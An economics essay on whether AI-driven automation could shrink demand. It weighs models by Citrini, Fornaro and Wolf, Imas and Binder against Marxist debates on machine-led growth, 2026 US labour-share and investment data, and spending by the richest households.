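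The slump reinforces itself because firms replace white-collar staff with AI, the dismissed staff spend less, and firms that lose sales as a result buy more AI to cut costs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Losses like hers sharply reduce shops' sales because the top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending. These high earners' savings also hide the damage for two or three quarters. Later, borrowers default on mortgages and corporate loans, and credit tightens.

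Weak sales normally make firms invest less, which would slow the layoffs. Citrini argues that there is "no natural brake" of this kind with AI, because firms pay for it out of their wage bill. In its example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples even though its total costs fall by $15 million.

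The economist Brian Albrecht replied within days, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), that there are at least two brakes. He first attacks the idea of "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Every dollar of output is somebody's income. The $15 million that the company saves goes to its owners or its customers, and the owners either spend their share or save it, which finances investment. In Citrini's own scenario, technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. The other brake is that AI makes services cheaper, so people buy more of them.

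Albrecht is right about Ghost GDP, but the identity between income and spending also holds in a depression, so it cannot rule one out. Keynes's objection was that saving does not automatically become investment. Falling prices also do more to restore demand for a single product than for a whole economy. If wages fall as fast as prices, workers can buy no more than before, and their mortgages become harder to repay. A general fall in prices helps mainly if it leads the central bank to cut interest rates.

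Albrecht also argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care, it gives up ten units of coding for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have the comparative advantage in care. This is a good reason to expect people to find work, but it does not show how much the work will pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall.

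### A slump that policy can prevent

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), published two months later, models the missing step explicitly. It divides the population into workers, who spend everything they earn, and owners, who also value wealth for its own sake and save more of their income as they get richer. In the model, AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, which raises capacity but shifts income from workers to owners, who save much of it.

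In their numerical example, the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, and the economy's capacity eventually grows by 10%. They first assume that the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. Owners then have no reason to spend more than before, and because owners as a group earn what they spend, as Kalecki argued, their income stays at 40. That 40 is now 43% of output, so output falls from 100 to 40/0.43, or 93, and workers bear the entire loss.

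| | Before AI | After, interest rate unchanged | After, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

Investment does not raise output in the middle column because automation makes firms want more machines, weak sales make them want fewer, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The same formula gives an output of 42 if the labour share falls to 5%, as in the earlier example where owners' spending stayed fixed.

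Each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Unlike in that paper, wages here adjust slowly, so weak demand leaves people unemployed.

The last column shows what happens if the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed. Lower rates discourage owners from saving and make investment cheaper. Firms build the machines they need to use the new technology, and output grows. Workers consume less at first but end up better off, because 57% of 110 is more than 60% of 100.

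Citrini's memo dismisses rate cuts because they cannot stop an AI agent from doing a product manager's $180,000 job for $200 a month. They can't, but a rate cut still works if it persuades somebody to build or buy something else. The product manager may then find other work, though perhaps at lower pay.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. The first is inflation, which one would not expect from Albrecht's argument about falling prices. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the current wage. For everyone to stay employed, wages must fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. After a few years, the extra machines raise productivity enough to bring inflation slightly below target. A central bank that insisted on stable prices from the start would cause unemployment.

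### The interest-rate floor

The second difficulty comes after the investment boom. During the boom, the interest rate consistent with full employment rises, but afterward workers' weak spending pulls it below where it started. The central bank may then be unable to set a low enough rate, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a large negative return. At this interest-rate floor, unemployment rises and firms invest less, which also hurts the economy's capacity to produce.

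In the example, safe bonds initially return about 0.5% after inflation, and this return cannot fall below zero. The rate needed for full employment eventually falls only slightly below zero. With inflation at 2%, a central bank could cut the after-inflation rate to about −2%, so it could probably avoid the trap in this case. But the labour share in the example falls by just three percentage points, and a much larger fall would presumably require a much lower rate.

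Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, or equivalent cuts in labour taxes. The government taxes owners to pay part of each firm's wage bill. This makes hiring cheaper, which holds down inflation, and gives workers more to spend. By their formula, a subsidy of 5% of the wage bill would bring workers' income back from 57% to 60% of output. The subsidy encourages investment in a slump, because firms expect more sales, but reduces it at full employment, because the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset the extra spending.

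The remedy works best for small changes. If the labour share without a subsidy were 5%, the government would have to pay about 92% of the wage bill to bring workers' share back to 60%. The model also assumes that the subsidy is too small to affect which tasks firms automate, which could hardly be true at 92%.

Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. They leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could make both firms and owners spend more.

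### Owners who have enough

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, looks for the conditions under which AI would make an economy shrink. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, where each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing, and the owners want only 200 items a day although the machines could supply 10,000.

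The owners are satiated, meaning they have as much as they want at any price. Imas's real-world example is lighting, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People now use far more light than they did in 1800, but nowhere near 40,000 times more.

His numerical model has no investment at first, so output equals consumption. Households consume a baseline amount whatever they earn, plus a fraction of their income, which is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. This gives

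output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

With a labour share of 0.60, the average propensity to consume is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. Baseline consumption is 38, so output is 38/0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05, and the average propensity falls to 0.235. Prices drop by 30%, but baseline consumption rises only to 40 because people near satiation buy little more. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

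Imas concludes that the labour share has to fall a long way before output shrinks. That depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices drop, as his formula shows for other values:

| Labour share after AI | Output if baseline consumption is 40 | If it is 60 | If it is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | 133 | 178 |
| 30% | 68 | 102 | 136 |
| 5% | 52 | 78 | 105 |

With his own figure of 40, output starts to shrink once the labour share falls below about 57%, only three percentage points under its starting level. If baseline consumption doubled, output would grow even with almost no wages. The decline in the example therefore depends mostly on satiation and on the assumption that nobody invests.

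Imas then adds investment, which initially makes up 15% of output. Keeping output at 100 after the fall in wages would take investment of more than 50, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, firms respond to weak sales by investing less, and output falls to about 37.

That is lower than the 52 he got without investment, even though investment adds spending, because firms in this version invest in proportion to their sales. His figures imply baseline consumption of 23, which lower prices do not raise, and investment that stays at 15% of output. Output is then 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or 37, and investment is less than 6. If firms had kept investing 15, output would have been about 50. The model shows how far output falls if investment falls with sales, but it does not show that investment would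 fall when a new technology is giving firms reasons to build.

Imas himself thinks a contraction is unlikely. He expects people to keep an advantage for some time in work that needs physical presence, trust or a legally responsible human, so wages would fall more gradually. People also keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and owners' savings could pay to develop more of them. Finally, he expects governments to step in before the economy shrinks, perhaps with a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. He still thinks weak demand could slow growth, and warns that millions of people could be worse off while GDP keeps rising.

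His first reason would not apply under full automation, but the argument about new wants still would, and it would be stronger if AI is good at inventing products.

### Why demand might hold up

Imas returned to the question in June 2026 in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI. Imas says demand would collapse only if rich people both reached a hard limit beyond which they wanted to buy nothing more and didn't invest the money they left unspent. Trammell had told him that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of his essay.

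Patel finds the second condition harder to believe. It requires that nobody wants to build more data centres to run AI that can do nearly any job.

On the first, Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who tries to predict the effects of automation from the goods available at the time. This economist might expect people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend everything else on singers. But people found many other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. The analogy is evidence against satiation in general, but it is weaker on timing, since new wants took centuries to develop and a slump can happen within a few years.

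Trammell also expects that capital productive enough to automate a lot of work would probably bring high interest rates, or rapidly falling prices for whatever machines make. High rates would give a central bank plenty of room to cut. This contradicts the later stage of Fornaro and Wolf's model, where rates fall to the floor. Much of the disagreement comes from how productive each side expects AI to be. Fornaro and Wolf assume a 10% gain in capacity. If AI replaces many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they are, there is a real danger that rates will fall to the floor. If it multiplies what the economy can produce, investment should stay attractive for much longer.

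Imas thinks a slow decline in pay might be one of the worst outcomes. He expects governments to treat a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points as a national emergency and respond as they did to Covid. He contrasts this with American telephone operators, whom machines replaced gradually between 1920 and 1940. They mostly found other work at lower pay. A whole economy could lose purchasing power this way without any single moment that forces governments to act.

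### When people save too little

Falling wages can also shrink an economy in the opposite way, through a shortage of saving. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes smart machines that "undermine their customer base", in one version of its summary. The mechanism, which Imas's essay explains, is different from the one in Citrini's spiral, though the description sounds similar.

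People in this model live for two periods. They work and save when young and live on their savings when old, so young people's wages pay for the economy's machines and buildings. Some of them write software. When software starts to last longer, demand for programmers rises at first because their work stays useful for longer. But as good code accumulates, firms need fewer programmers. Programmers move into services that only humans provide, and wages fall there too. The next generation of young people earns less and saves less, so the stock of machines and buildings shrinks.

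In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a much higher propensity to save, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) likewise find in a companion paper, *Robots*, that harm to young workers and later generations is more likely when saving is low. They also find cases where a small improvement in robots does harm but a large one helps.

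So the lasting problem is a lack of capital, even though Benzell and colleagues describe it as a loss of demand. It is hard to see how this shortage could occur alongside the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where rich owners save too much. The slump calls for giving money to people who will spend it, while the capital shortage calls for giving it to people who will invest it. Imas favours public ownership of capital partly because it could support both spending and investment.

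Each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a lot of time to react. The mechanism also depends on wages being the main source of saving. If a few rich owners hold most of the capital and reinvest their profits, falling wages need not reduce investment.

### What US data show so far

The American labour share has fallen from 63.9% of business output in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). A broader measure, all pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. The Main Street Independent (2026) reports, in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

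Most of this decline came before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the business measure back to 1947 and shows that it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010.

Layoffs don't explain the latest drop either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that people worked slightly more hours in the second quarter than a year earlier. Labour costs per unit of business output rose by 1.4% over the year, while the price of that output rose by 4.7%. That difference is enough to cut the labour share by nearly two percentage points. Hourly pay was roughly flat after inflation.

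Employment has held up. In the June conversation, Imas said the employment rate for people of prime working age was the highest on record apart from 2000. In November, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters, though he also saw signs that AI was replacing some younger, less experienced ones. Consumer spending grew in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

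Interest rates are not stuck near zero either. 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) appeared in early November alongside a report that Hammack, a Federal Reserve official, wanted to raise rates gradually because inflation was getting worse.

If anything, the data look like the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, with high investment, rising prices, plenty of jobs and a falling labour share. But inflation has many possible causes, and productivity grew by about 2% over the year to the second quarter, close to its average since 1947. The fall in spending that Citrini's spiral depends on had not begun by the third quarter of 2026, but this does not refute Citrini's scenario, in which the recession does not start until 2027.

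In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a three-point fall in the labour share cuts output by 7% if interest rates don't respond. The American labour share has fallen by 11 points since early 2000, yet output has grown considerably, so other spending must have made up for the lost wages. The Federal Reserve probably helped by keeping its main interest rate near zero for about nine of those years. This suggests that an economy can absorb a moderate fall in the labour share over a couple of decades, but a fall to 5% would be about four times as large and might happen much faster.

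## Growth in which machines are used to make more machines

In the earlier example, the fall in wages from 60 to 5 left output worth 55 without a buyer. Firms could buy that output themselves, as new machines and buildings, and use those to make still more machines. For a few years this would be an ordinary investment boom. Marxists in the early twentieth century argued bitterly about whether it could go on indefinitely with most people buying almost nothing.

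### Coal and iron

Karl Marx divided the economy into two departments. The first makes means of production, such as coal, iron and machines, and the second makes consumer goods. (Kalecki got three departments by splitting the second into goods for owners and goods for workers.) Firms in the second department buy their machines from the first, and the first department's workers and owners buy their food and clothes from the second. In one of Marx's numerical examples, owners consume half their profits and spend the rest on more machines and workers. Both departments then grow every year, and all their output is sold.

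Tugan-Baranovsky put different numbers into Marx's scheme and concluded that total demand can grow while consumption shrinks. When a machine replaces a worker, demand for bread and shirts falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises to compensate. The same happens when an owner consumes less and invests more. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes his extreme case, in which "one single worker would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion". The machines make more machines, plus consumer goods for the owners. If the owners would rather accumulate than consume, coal and iron are used to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out.

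Tugan-Baranovsky's one condition was that industries grow in the right proportions, with enough coal for the ironworks and enough iron for the machine builders. He thought crises came from wrong proportions, and that workers' poverty did not contribute to them.

Tugan-Baranovsky's evidence was that mining and other producers of industrial inputs were growing faster than consumer industries in every industrial country. The German Marxist Karl Kautsky, whom Luxemburg quotes, had a more ordinary explanation for this. Peasant households had once grown their own flax and made their own linen, but by his time hundreds of businesses, including makers of rails and steam engines, might contribute to a single shirt. More firms were selling to other firms, but somebody still had to buy the shirt. Kautsky's explanation is a good reason to discount the evidence, though it does not show that Tugan-Baranovsky's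 economy is impossible.

### Luxemburg's objection

Luxemburg thought it was absurd for an economy to grow by using machines to make more machines. Coal mining would expand so that ironmaking could expand, and ironmaking would expand so that firms could build more machines, without anyone ever benefiting. She called this an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". If owners do not consume the extra output themselves, she asked, "for whose sake do they produce?"

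Luxemburg also asks who buys the growing surplus, and gives the answer that follows from the scheme, "the capitalists themselves and they alone". The ironmaster buys coal and the mine owner buys machines. If they keep doing so, nothing goes unsold. She objects that all this buying has no purpose. Owners might well lack a motive to continue, but that doesn't mean they lack customers.

In Marx's example, owners always spend five times as much on machines and materials as on wages. Luxemburg also argues from a version in which this ratio rises to 6, 7 and then 8, as it would if technology were replacing workers, and workers produce more for their pay. The economy is then short of means of production by 16 units in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, with an equal surplus of consumer goods each year. Owners in the first department could make up the shortage by investing more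 of their profits, but they would then consume less, leaving even more consumer goods unsold.

This mismatch could happen, since shirts can't be used as machines. But it persists in her example because each department keeps expanding as before. Firms that could not sell their shirts would presumably stop building shirt factories, and investors would build machine works instead. The switch might take years and ruin some owners, but the mismatch would not have to be permanent.

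Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, thought both of them were wrong. He pointed out that factories use "extremely concrete machines". A loom can only weave, so more looms eventually mean more cloth. If nobody can afford the cloth, the slump spreads back to the loom makers and the ironworks. He wrote that digging coal and iron only to produce more coal and iron would have the same economic importance as making the last worker spit at the ceiling all day.

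The point about looms is strong against an economy that makes specialised machines for consumer industries, but weaker against one that makes power stations, computers and general-purpose robots, which can help to build more of themselves. Bukharin also argued that producing the extra fuel would take extra workers, who would buy consumer goods. That would not be true under full automation. The remark about spitting at the ceiling, like much of Luxemburg's case, is about purpose.

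### Compute and energy

The mathematician John von Neumann later worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. In his model, firms make goods out of other goods, and the goods workers live on count as an input, like fuel. Suppose an economy has no workers and only two goods, compute and energy.

| To make one unit of | Compute used up | Energy used up |
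|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Firms start with 80 units each of compute and energy. They use 40 units of compute and 20 of energy to make 100 units of compute, and the remaining 40 of compute and 60 of energy to make 100 units of energy. With 100 units of each, they can make 125 of each in the next period, so the economy grows by 25% a period. No other mix of the two goods would allow faster steady growth.

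Every unit has a buyer. Suppose that a unit of energy sells for 2, a unit of compute sells for 1, and each industry has made 100 units. The compute firms keep 50 units of compute, sell the other 50 to the energy firms, and spend the money on 25 units of energy. The energy firms keep the remaining 75. Each industry now has exactly what it needs to make 125 units. Each also earns a return of 25%, because a unit of compute costs 0.8 to make and a unit of energy costs 1.6.

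Consumption slows growth. If people consume a share c of each good, then

growth factor = (1 − c)/0.8

With no consumption, the growth factor is 1.25. If people consume a tenth of output, it is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so growth falls from 25% to 12.5%. If they consume a fifth, the factor is 1 and growth stops.

Tugan-Baranovsky was therefore right that an economy can sell everything it makes without consumers, but only while its firms are expanding. Suppose the firms have 100 units of each good and want to make another 100 of each. This uses up only 80 of each, so 20 of each have no buyer. If the firms cut production to 80, making another 80 uses up only 64, and 16 are left over. If they keep cutting production to match their sales, output shrinks towards zero.

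A machine economy that stops growing therefore needs final buyers for its surplus, which in this example is a fifth of output. This is the part of Luxemburg's objection that is logically sound. Investment can replace consumers entirely only if the economy grows at its maximum rate, and the slower it grows, the larger the share of output that final buyers have to purchase.

### How quickly industry could copy itself

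In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies von Neumann's method to the United States. The longer technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. It assumes full automation but no other new technology. The table shows how long the economy would take to double, with each row adding an assumption to the ones above it.

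| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of what firms could use for growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

At present, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Binder attributes this to a lack of workers to staff extra factories. Robots remove this limit because factories can make them too. *We Won't be Missed*, a study of growth after AI can do all essential work, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that growth depends on the expansion of compute and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

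The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculation looks a lot like the one Tugan-Baranovsky imagined. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up less than 2%. The United States now produces far more services and consumer goods than such an economy would, and the machine tools for building robots would be scarce at first, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Here, Luxemburg's mismatch between departments delays growth but doesn't block it permanently.

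Limits on natural resources would slow growth but wouldn't stop it soon. If mining, oil and gas needed ten times as much equipment for the same output, plants running around the clock would take about 2.2 years to double the economy instead of 0.9, not counting construction delays. Oil is the biggest problem, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. With electricity from nuclear or solar power at the costs expected for 2030, the economy could double in about a year and a half.

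Such growth cannot continue forever. After 100 periods of 25% growth, the compute and energy economy would be about five billion times its original size. The effect on demand depends on what stops the growth. Poorer ores and worse sites raise the amount of input that each unit of output needs. Once that amount has risen by a quarter, firms need all their output to replace what they use up, which leaves no surplus to sell. But if something else caps the economy's size, such as a legal limit on new power plants, and the input needed per unit stays low, the surplus remains and the economy needs final buyers.

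Binder's figures show how much an automated economy could produce if somebody ordered all the machines, but they do not show that anybody would order them. Binder expects the investment opportunity to be so large that "capital would flood in".

### Placing the orders

Kalecki returned to the dispute in 1967 and concluded, according to *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), that Tugan-Baranovsky's path is possible in principle. If capitalists agreed to invest everything they do not consume, all output would sell. But "they certainly do not invest as a class". Each firm decides for itself how much to invest, based on what it expects to sell.

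In the compute and energy economy, this could easily go wrong. Suppose firms have just made 100 units of each good and expect demand to grow by only 10%. To make 110 of each they need 88 units of each, so 12 go unsold. Their forecast was too cautious, but each firm sees its unsold goods and thinks it was too optimistic, so it will probably order even less next time. Economists call this Harrod instability, after Roy Harrod. A government or group of consumers that reliably bought the 12 unsold units of each good would prevent the glut. Falling prices or interest rates might also prevent it, if they led firms to expand faster.

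Firms can also misjudge the proportions. Suppose they use 100 units each of compute and energy to make 150 of compute and 100 of energy, when they should have made 125 of each. If they then return to making equal amounts, energy limits them to 125 of each, and a third of the compute sits idle. Without the mistake, they would have made about 156 of each. *Universal Growth in Production Economies* (2018) gives a more extreme example with two producers. If both keep their own goods, the economy shrinks by 1% a period. It can grow if they exchange, but one producer must send the other nearly everything it makes, and holding back even 2% would stop growth.

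*Short note on the supermultiplier* therefore treats long-run growth as dependent on spending that does not itself add capacity, such as government purchases, exports and purchases on consumer credit. In its account, firms invest to build whatever capacity they need to serve that spending. If this is right, machine-building could magnify growth that started elsewhere but could not keep growth going alone.

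That seems a reasonable description of most industries today. A brewery does not double its capacity in the hope that other breweries will do the same. But it may not describe a highly automated economy with a few very large owners. A company that owned mines, power stations, chip factories and robot works could place the orders itself, without guessing what thousands of other firms would do. Large owners would then make it easier to do without workers' spending, whereas in *The AI Layoff Trap* larger firms preserve more of that spending because they automate less.

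### A reason to keep investing

Even perfectly coordinated owners need a reason to keep reinvesting. Suppose an owner can earn 25% a period and discounts the future at the same rate. An investment of 100 grows to 125 after one period or 931 after ten, and the owner values either sum at 100 today, so they lose nothing by waiting, however long they wait. But if the owner cares only about consumption and never takes anything out, the investment is worth nothing to them.

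So owners of this kind need to expect some final use, though it can be small and distant. If people consume 1% of output, the compute and energy economy still grows by 23.75% a period. After 25 periods, they would consume more than if they had consumed 10% of output from the start. If returns stay high, the rise in consumption that Hobson and Mummery thought must come soon can therefore be delayed, but it must come eventually unless owners want something other than consumption.

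Binder argues that countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, since industrial capacity is also military capacity. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each could grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything. After two years, a country that does so will produce about twice as much as one that reinvests half. People who would rather consume may therefore feel they have to reinvest.

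*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) extends this argument to an economy without people, where demand would consist almost entirely of firms' own investment. This investment would serve no purpose, but it would continue because competition favours the firms that grow fastest. In the compute and energy economy, a firm that reinvests everything would be nearly three times as large after ten periods as one that started at the same size and paid out a tenth of its output. Luxemburg asked for whose sake the owners produce, and the best answer is that this pattern can survive without benefiting anyone.

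This kind of selection explains why fast-growing firms would come to dominate an economy that is already expanding, but not who would order the machines in the first place. It also would not prevent a glut in which every firm cuts back at once. The explanation also depends on growth keeping firms alive, but a firm that builds far ahead of its customers may go bankrupt.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025) starts from the premise that investment stops when it no longer earns returns. It argues that past investment booms ended because only people could turn new products into further productivity growth. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by moving people around. If AI could do the inventing, higher productivity would keep making machines cheaper to build, and firms might earn returns indefinitely by selling to one another. This is possible, but cheaper machines help a firm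 only if it can sell what they make. The buyers have to be other growing firms or someone who wants the product, so the coordination problem remains.

### AI investment in 2026

The United States is having a large investment boom, though consumers still matter a great deal. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. Business investment rose at a rate of 12.7% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Investment in information processing equipment rose at 37.4% and in software at 9.6%.

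In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI accounted for around one-third of growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.3 points from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. That would be about 38% of a 3.4% growth rate, so the two estimates are fairly close.

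Figures for AI investment may overstate how far AI supports demand for American output, because the country imports much of the equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) uses revised third-quarter figures to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. Their contributions to growth roughly cancel out. The comparison leaves out data centre buildings and power stations, which probably do more for domestic demand. Imports do not reduce demand for the world as a whole, because an American firm's purchase of a foreign chip adds to demand in another country.

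AI firms and their suppliers can also finance one another, which makes the boom look circular. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips from the chip maker. Only the chip purchase adds to aggregate demand. The sales are real, but the chip maker funded them itself. Circular trade can work. In the example above, compute and energy firms sell only to each other and earn 25%, because each round of trade leaves them with more of what both industries need. But if the AI company's chips never earn enough to pay for the next order, the chip maker has exchanged its product for worthless shares.

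Some evidence suggests that investors are already outbidding other buyers. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Households buying computers are competing with data centres for chips. Builders in several parts of the country cannot find enough construction workers, partly because of deportations, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

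Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. Rainey, in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), attributes this to data centres squeezing out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. These explanations may overlap, because many people think AI spending has pushed up long-term interest rates. Baker is unsure, and suggests long-term rates may have risen because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher.

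Binder expects higher prices and scarce workers in the early years of an automated boom, when investors compete with everyone else for machinery. These conditions also suggest that AI investment is currently taking resources from other uses more than it is making up for missing customers, because builders would be looking for work if demand were seriously short.

None of this tests Tugan-Baranovsky's claim yet, because companies that build data centres today presumably expect to sell AI services to households, or to firms that serve households. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* suggests watching for a falling share of household consumption in GDP, along with high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth. In the third quarter, consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8%, faster than the overall economy. Baker thinks rising share prices drove much of that spending, which would mean that it also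 depends on the AI boom, through shareholders.

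## Production for a wealthy minority

Output that firms do not reinvest in machines needs a final buyer, and the firms' owners could be that buyer. Sales revenue depends on total spending, however few the customers. A shipyard that sells one yacht for 30 million takes in as much as a car maker that sells 1,000 cars for 30,000 each. An economy could therefore switch its machines and materials from cars to yachts, and from flats to palaces, without losing revenue.

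In the running example, if investment stays at 25, owners have to raise their consumption from 15 to 70 to fill the missing 55. They would have to consume all of their extra profit, but under the spending rule used so far, they consume only a fifth of it. If automation also doubled what the economy could produce, and investment doubled to 50, owners would have to consume 140, which is more than nine times their original 15 and a larger increase than Malthus's free-spending landlords ever had to make.

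American evidence suggests that wealthy owners would not spend enough out of habit to replace mass consumer demand. According to a Federal Reserve note (2025), consumer spending responds less to the wealth of high-income households than to that of other households. Much of the wealth that Americans gained in the 15 years before the note went to high-income households, and it raised consumption less than earlier gains would have.

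### How much an elite can take

In many pre-industrial societies, most production beyond what people needed to survive was for a small elite. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) calculates how unequal such a society can become, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it.

Suppose mean income is α times subsistence, and everyone outside a tiny elite gets only subsistence. Out of every α units of income, ordinary people receive 1 and the elite receives α − 1. With two groups like these, the Gini coefficient equals the elite's share of income minus its share of the population. If the elite is small enough to ignore its share of the population, this gives

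highest possible Gini = (α − 1)/α

Milanovic and colleagues call this limit the inequality possibility frontier. The maximum Gini is 0.5 when mean income is twice subsistence and 0.9 when it is ten times subsistence. In their illustration, 100 people each need 10 to survive. If total income is 1,050 and 99 people get 10 each, one rich person can take the remaining 60, and the Gini is 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000, the same person can take 1,010, and the Gini is 0.495.

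They then compare this limit with estimates of actual inequality in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. On average, inequality was 77% of the limit. It was 75% in Rome, 48% in Java in 1924, and above 100% in Moghul India in 1750 and in New Spain (mostly today's Mexico) around 1790. The figures above 100% may come from measurement error, for example if the assumed subsistence level was too high for those places. Milanovic and colleagues also suggest that some people there were living below subsistence, which people can survive only for a time.

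These societies show that an economy can last for centuries while most people buy little beyond necessities. They are weaker evidence that an economy can do without mass consumption. Mean income in Rome was about 2.1 times subsistence, so keeping everyone alive took nearly half of all income. Many people also ate food they grew themselves, which didn't need a buyer.

A rich economy could concentrate income much further. American mean income in 2000 was about 78 times the same subsistence level, so bare subsistence for everyone would have taken only 1.3% of total income. Actual inequality was about 40% of the maximum possible with everyone at or above subsistence.

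The frontier includes subsistence because if an elite took everything, the rest of the population would soon die. Owners whose machines did all the work could lose everyone else and still have their income. Without a subsistence requirement, the highest possible Gini is 1, which is barely above 0.987 for a country as rich as the United States. The bigger difference is that feeding people would no longer be a cost of production, so owners would need some other reason to pay for it. Fear of rebellion might be one, as it was for earlier elites.

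### Who buys things in America

The richest tenth of Americans may already account for nearly half of all consumer spending, or less than a quarter, depending on the method. The high estimates come from Moody's Analytics, which put the share at 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's has since changed its method to allow for taxes, and its new figure for 2025 is 45.8% (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Citrini's memo put the share above half.

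Moody's estimates each income group's spending without observing what anyone buys. It uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each group saves, then counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending (Horwich 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*). Any error in income or saving therefore becomes an error in spending.

In the government's Consumer Expenditure Surveys, the top tenth of households accounted for 22.9% of spending in 2024. But the spending that households report adds up to less than 60% of consumption in the national accounts, and people with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. A prototype government series adjusts the survey data to match the national accounts, but still relies on the survey for much of its information about who buys what.

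Estimates of the top fifth's share of consumer spending show a similar gap. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports a Moody's estimate of 60%. Dallas Fed economists Hoham and Yang got 57% in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, using a version of the Moody's method that subtracts taxes. The averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) imply about 39%.

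| Method | Top tenth | Top fifth | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's: income minus estimated saving | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (2026) | Rising; top fifth was at 50% before the dot-com bubble |
| Dallas Fed version | – | 57% (2020–25) | Up from 53% in the 1990s |
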